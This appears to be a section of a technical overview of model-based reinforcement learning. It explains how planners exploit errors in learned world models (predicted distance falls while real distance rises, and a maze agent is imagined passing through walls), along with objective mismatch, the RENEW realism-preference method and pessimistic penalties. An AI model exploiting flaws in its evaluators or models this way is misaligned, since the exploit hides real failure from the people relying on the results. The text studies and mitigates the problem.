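Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, compared predicted and real distances at 720 points in a maze where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal. The planner adjusted its actions up to 90 times to lower the predicted distance to its current target, measured on compressed images. The first ten adjustments reduced the real distance from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90, the real distance was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The gap between the predicted and real distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

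The researchers then tested whether the same model could rank plans. At each of 300 points, they carried out eight plans from the same simulator state. The correlation between predicted and real rankings was 0.41 for action sequences taken from recordings, but −0.03 for plans the planner had optimised against the model. A test on recordings would therefore have greatly overstated how well the model could rank the plans the agent was going to use. *CriticJEPA* instead trains a network on recorded behaviour to propose plans and uses the world model mainly to choose between them. Choosing from 100 such proposals gave a real distance of 20.2, better than any amount of adjustment the researchers tested.

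*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with sampling exploited the learned model more than sampling alone. Every planner it compared overestimated its return, by about 2 for plans of ten steps and about 2.5 for plans of 30. According to the paper, some optimism was expected because of how the value estimates were trained, so a gap between predicted and real return doesn't prove that the search caused it.

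*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the possibility of exploitation is nearly unavoidable. If an agent can choose from all policies, or even from all those close to the best, a learned dynamics model must reverse the order of some pair unless it ranks every policy as reality does or rates them all the same. The paper then asks when the reversals stay small. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the predicted and true probabilities of any outcome of a step never differ by more than δ. The two models then can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions if

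$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, the horizon can be at most 11 steps. For a horizon of 100 steps, δ would have to be about 0.0001. Since δ is the worst error in any situation, a network that predicts images is unlikely to keep it that small.

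### Accurate predictions that don't improve control

Improving a dynamics model's average accuracy doesn't reliably help the agent. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train the dynamics model to assign the highest possible probability to the recorded observations, without regard to reward, but the planner then uses the model to maximise reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model of limited size that learns to predict the background of a picture well but neglects a small moving object, because the background contains more pixels.

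Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 dynamics models for a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 for the running robot HalfCheetah. Models that were more accurate on expert behaviour tended to yield more reward, though with many exceptions. They found no clear relationship between reward and accuracy across the whole range of situations.

They also searched for a small change that would harm the agent without lowering the model's measured accuracy. They altered only the last layer of one cart model, about 1% of its parameters, which reduced the reward from 176 to 98 but slightly improved the model's score on held-out data.

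Another of their tests kept the same dynamics models and changed only the reward, so that the cart had to balance the pole at different positions along the track. Performance dropped for positions far from the centre, where the models had little training data. The models had already been weak there, but the old reward had never led the agent to those positions. An investigator who knew only that the agent had worked before the reward changed would probably suspect the new reward instead.

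Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to prediction errors near an expert's path. This helped when data was scarce, but results varied more with larger datasets. Training only on points very close to the path made the agent fragile. The method also requires the expert's path in advance, which an engineer often doesn't have.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts 46 papers that propose solutions into four groups. Methods in the first group correct for differences between the training data and the situations that the policy reaches. Those in the second derive the training of the dynamics model and the policy from one probabilistic problem, and those in the third train both through the planning procedure. The fourth and largest group trains the dynamics model to give correct values, even if its predicted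 observations are wrong. The survey also cites evidence that performance improves less and less as the model becomes more accurate, and describes the relationship between accuracy and performance as highly nuanced.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the dynamics model and the policy on a single objective. A classifier learns to tell real steps from simulated ones. The model learns to produce steps that look real, and the policy learns to avoid situations where the model's steps don't. The agent was competitive with earlier methods and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

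Joint training can pass errors in a reward model learned from people's judgements on to the dynamics model. If the reward model ignores apples, for example, a dynamics model trained only to give correct values under that reward need not learn to predict apples, so correcting the reward model later would not be enough. A dynamics model trained without rewards, as in ReQueST, does not have this problem, but it is still subject to objective mismatch.

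### Judging realism instead of success

People can also correct the dynamics model directly if they are asked which of its imagined clips is more realistic. *RENEW* describes two such clips of an agent in a maze. In one, the agent walks around a wall and reaches the goal in seven steps. In the other, it passes through the wall and arrives in three. A judge asked which clip does better at the task may prefer the second, and a reward model trained on that answer will favour passing through walls. The judge will reject the second clip if the question is about realism instead.

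The risk is greatest when the clips come from a planner that already maximises predicted reward, because the plans with the highest predicted reward are the most likely to contain such a shortcut. The 2023 system of Liu, Datta and colleagues uses a planner of this kind.

*RENEW* trains the dynamics model on answers about realism. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces a clip's total reward with the logarithm of the probability that the dynamics model gives to the clip:

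$$\ell_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \log \hat T_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t), \qquad P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0)-\ell_\theta(\sigma^1))}}$$

Here T̂ is the dynamics model's probability for each next situation. The loss is again the cross-entropy between the predicted and actual answers. For example, suppose an agent pushes against a wall, and the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to staying put and 0.6 to passing through. For clips of a single step, the predicted chance that the judge prefers staying put is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. If the judge prefers staying put, the loss is 1.39, and training makes that outcome more likely relative to passing through.

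Learning a whole dynamics model this way takes a very large number of answers, because each one contains little information about everything the model has to predict. In small puzzle games, it took about a million answers to reach errors comparable to, or in some games lower than, those of a model trained directly on 1,000 recorded steps.

Repairing an existing model took much less data. The researchers first trained maze models on 500 recorded steps for each network in an ensemble, then collected 1,600 answers, mostly about situations where the networks disagreed. In 10-by-10 mazes, the share of steps predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the situations were chosen at random. In 20-by-20 mazes, it rose from 87.9% to 94.9%.

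If the errors were independent and evenly spread, these figures would mean that the chance of predicting 20 steps in a row correctly rose from 7% to 57% in the smaller mazes. But a planner doesn't sample steps evenly and could still find the remaining errors. The experiments measured only prediction error and uncertainty, so they don't show how much better an agent would plan with the repaired models.

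Asking about uncertain situations didn't always work better than asking about random ones. In two simple control tasks with continuous motion, random questions gave lower errors when each question offered two candidate clips. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, random questions made the original model worse, while *RENEW* improved it. The paper suggests that random questions may overwrite correct predictions. The model generates both clips, so even the preferred one can be wrong.

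A program supplied the preferences instead of people, choosing whichever predicted step was closer to the true next situation. An engineer with access to the true next situation could train on it directly, and the paper calls this setup a diluted form of supervised learning. The case for the method therefore depends on whether people can reliably spot impossible steps, which the experiments didn't test. All the environments were also small, and none used camera images.

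### Avoiding uncertain situations

A more common response is to keep the agent away from situations where the dynamics model may be wrong. Methods of this kind are called pessimistic. In a simple version, the planner or policy works with a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where u is the uncertainty, often measured by disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics models, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *RENEW* describes three variants from 2020 and 2021. MOPO applies a penalty for disagreement, MOReL stops a simulated rollout when the uncertainty gets too high, and COMBO lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty explicitly.

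In the invented example with 128 plans, such a penalty would help if the models disagreed most about the plans they overrated. It would not help with an error that all the models shared, and *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* concludes that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation. A penalty based only on the dynamics also misses errors in the reward model. It would not have helped in Shooter either, because there a good plan looked worthless.

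Pessimism needs no human labels, but it discourages good plans that lead somewhere unfamiliar. Repairing the model, as *RENEW* does, takes people's time but could make those plans usable.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) casts doubt on the usual explanation of why pessimism works. It took methods that penalise uncertainty about the dynamics and replaced their learned dynamics with the true dynamics. Performance should have improved if errors in the dynamics model were the only problem, but the methods failed completely in most environments. With no model error there was no penalty, so the penalty must have been protecting the agent from some other fault in the training procedure.

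### Assigning blame when the parts depend on each other

In Shooter, an engineer could repair the agent by giving the dynamics model a larger patch or by training the reward model on the dynamics model's flawed pictures. As with the two faulty steps described earlier, each part looks fully responsible when tested alone. The better repair depends on how the engineer will use the models. A more accurate dynamics model can be used for every task, whereas a reward model fitted to one dynamics model's flaws may be wrong for the next version. If no available network can predict the game accurately, fitting the reward model may be the only option.

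Replacing a flawed part with a correct one can make an agent worse, as the perfect reward function did in Shooter and the true dynamics did in the pessimistic methods. A drop in performance after a substitution is therefore weak evidence that the original part was sound, because another part may have depended on its flaws. The comparison is fair only after the engineer has retrained or adjusted that other part too.

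The clip of the agent passing through a wall involves three faults. The dynamics model allows the move, the judge rates whether the agent succeeded even though the clip is impossible, and the reward model learns from that rating. Correcting only the dynamics model would stop the planner from using that wall, but the reward model would still give such shortcuts high scores, and the agent could take another one if a different error allowed it. If only the reward model were corrected, the planner could still send the agent through the wall whenever that reached the goal sooner. The engineer has to repair the dynamics model, remove the labels on impossible clips and retrain the reward model.

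Wei and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. Engineers often develop the part that forecasts traffic separately from the part that controls the car, and both can pass their own tests but fail when combined. The same applies to a reward model and a dynamics model, so an engineer has to test the pair again after retraining either one.
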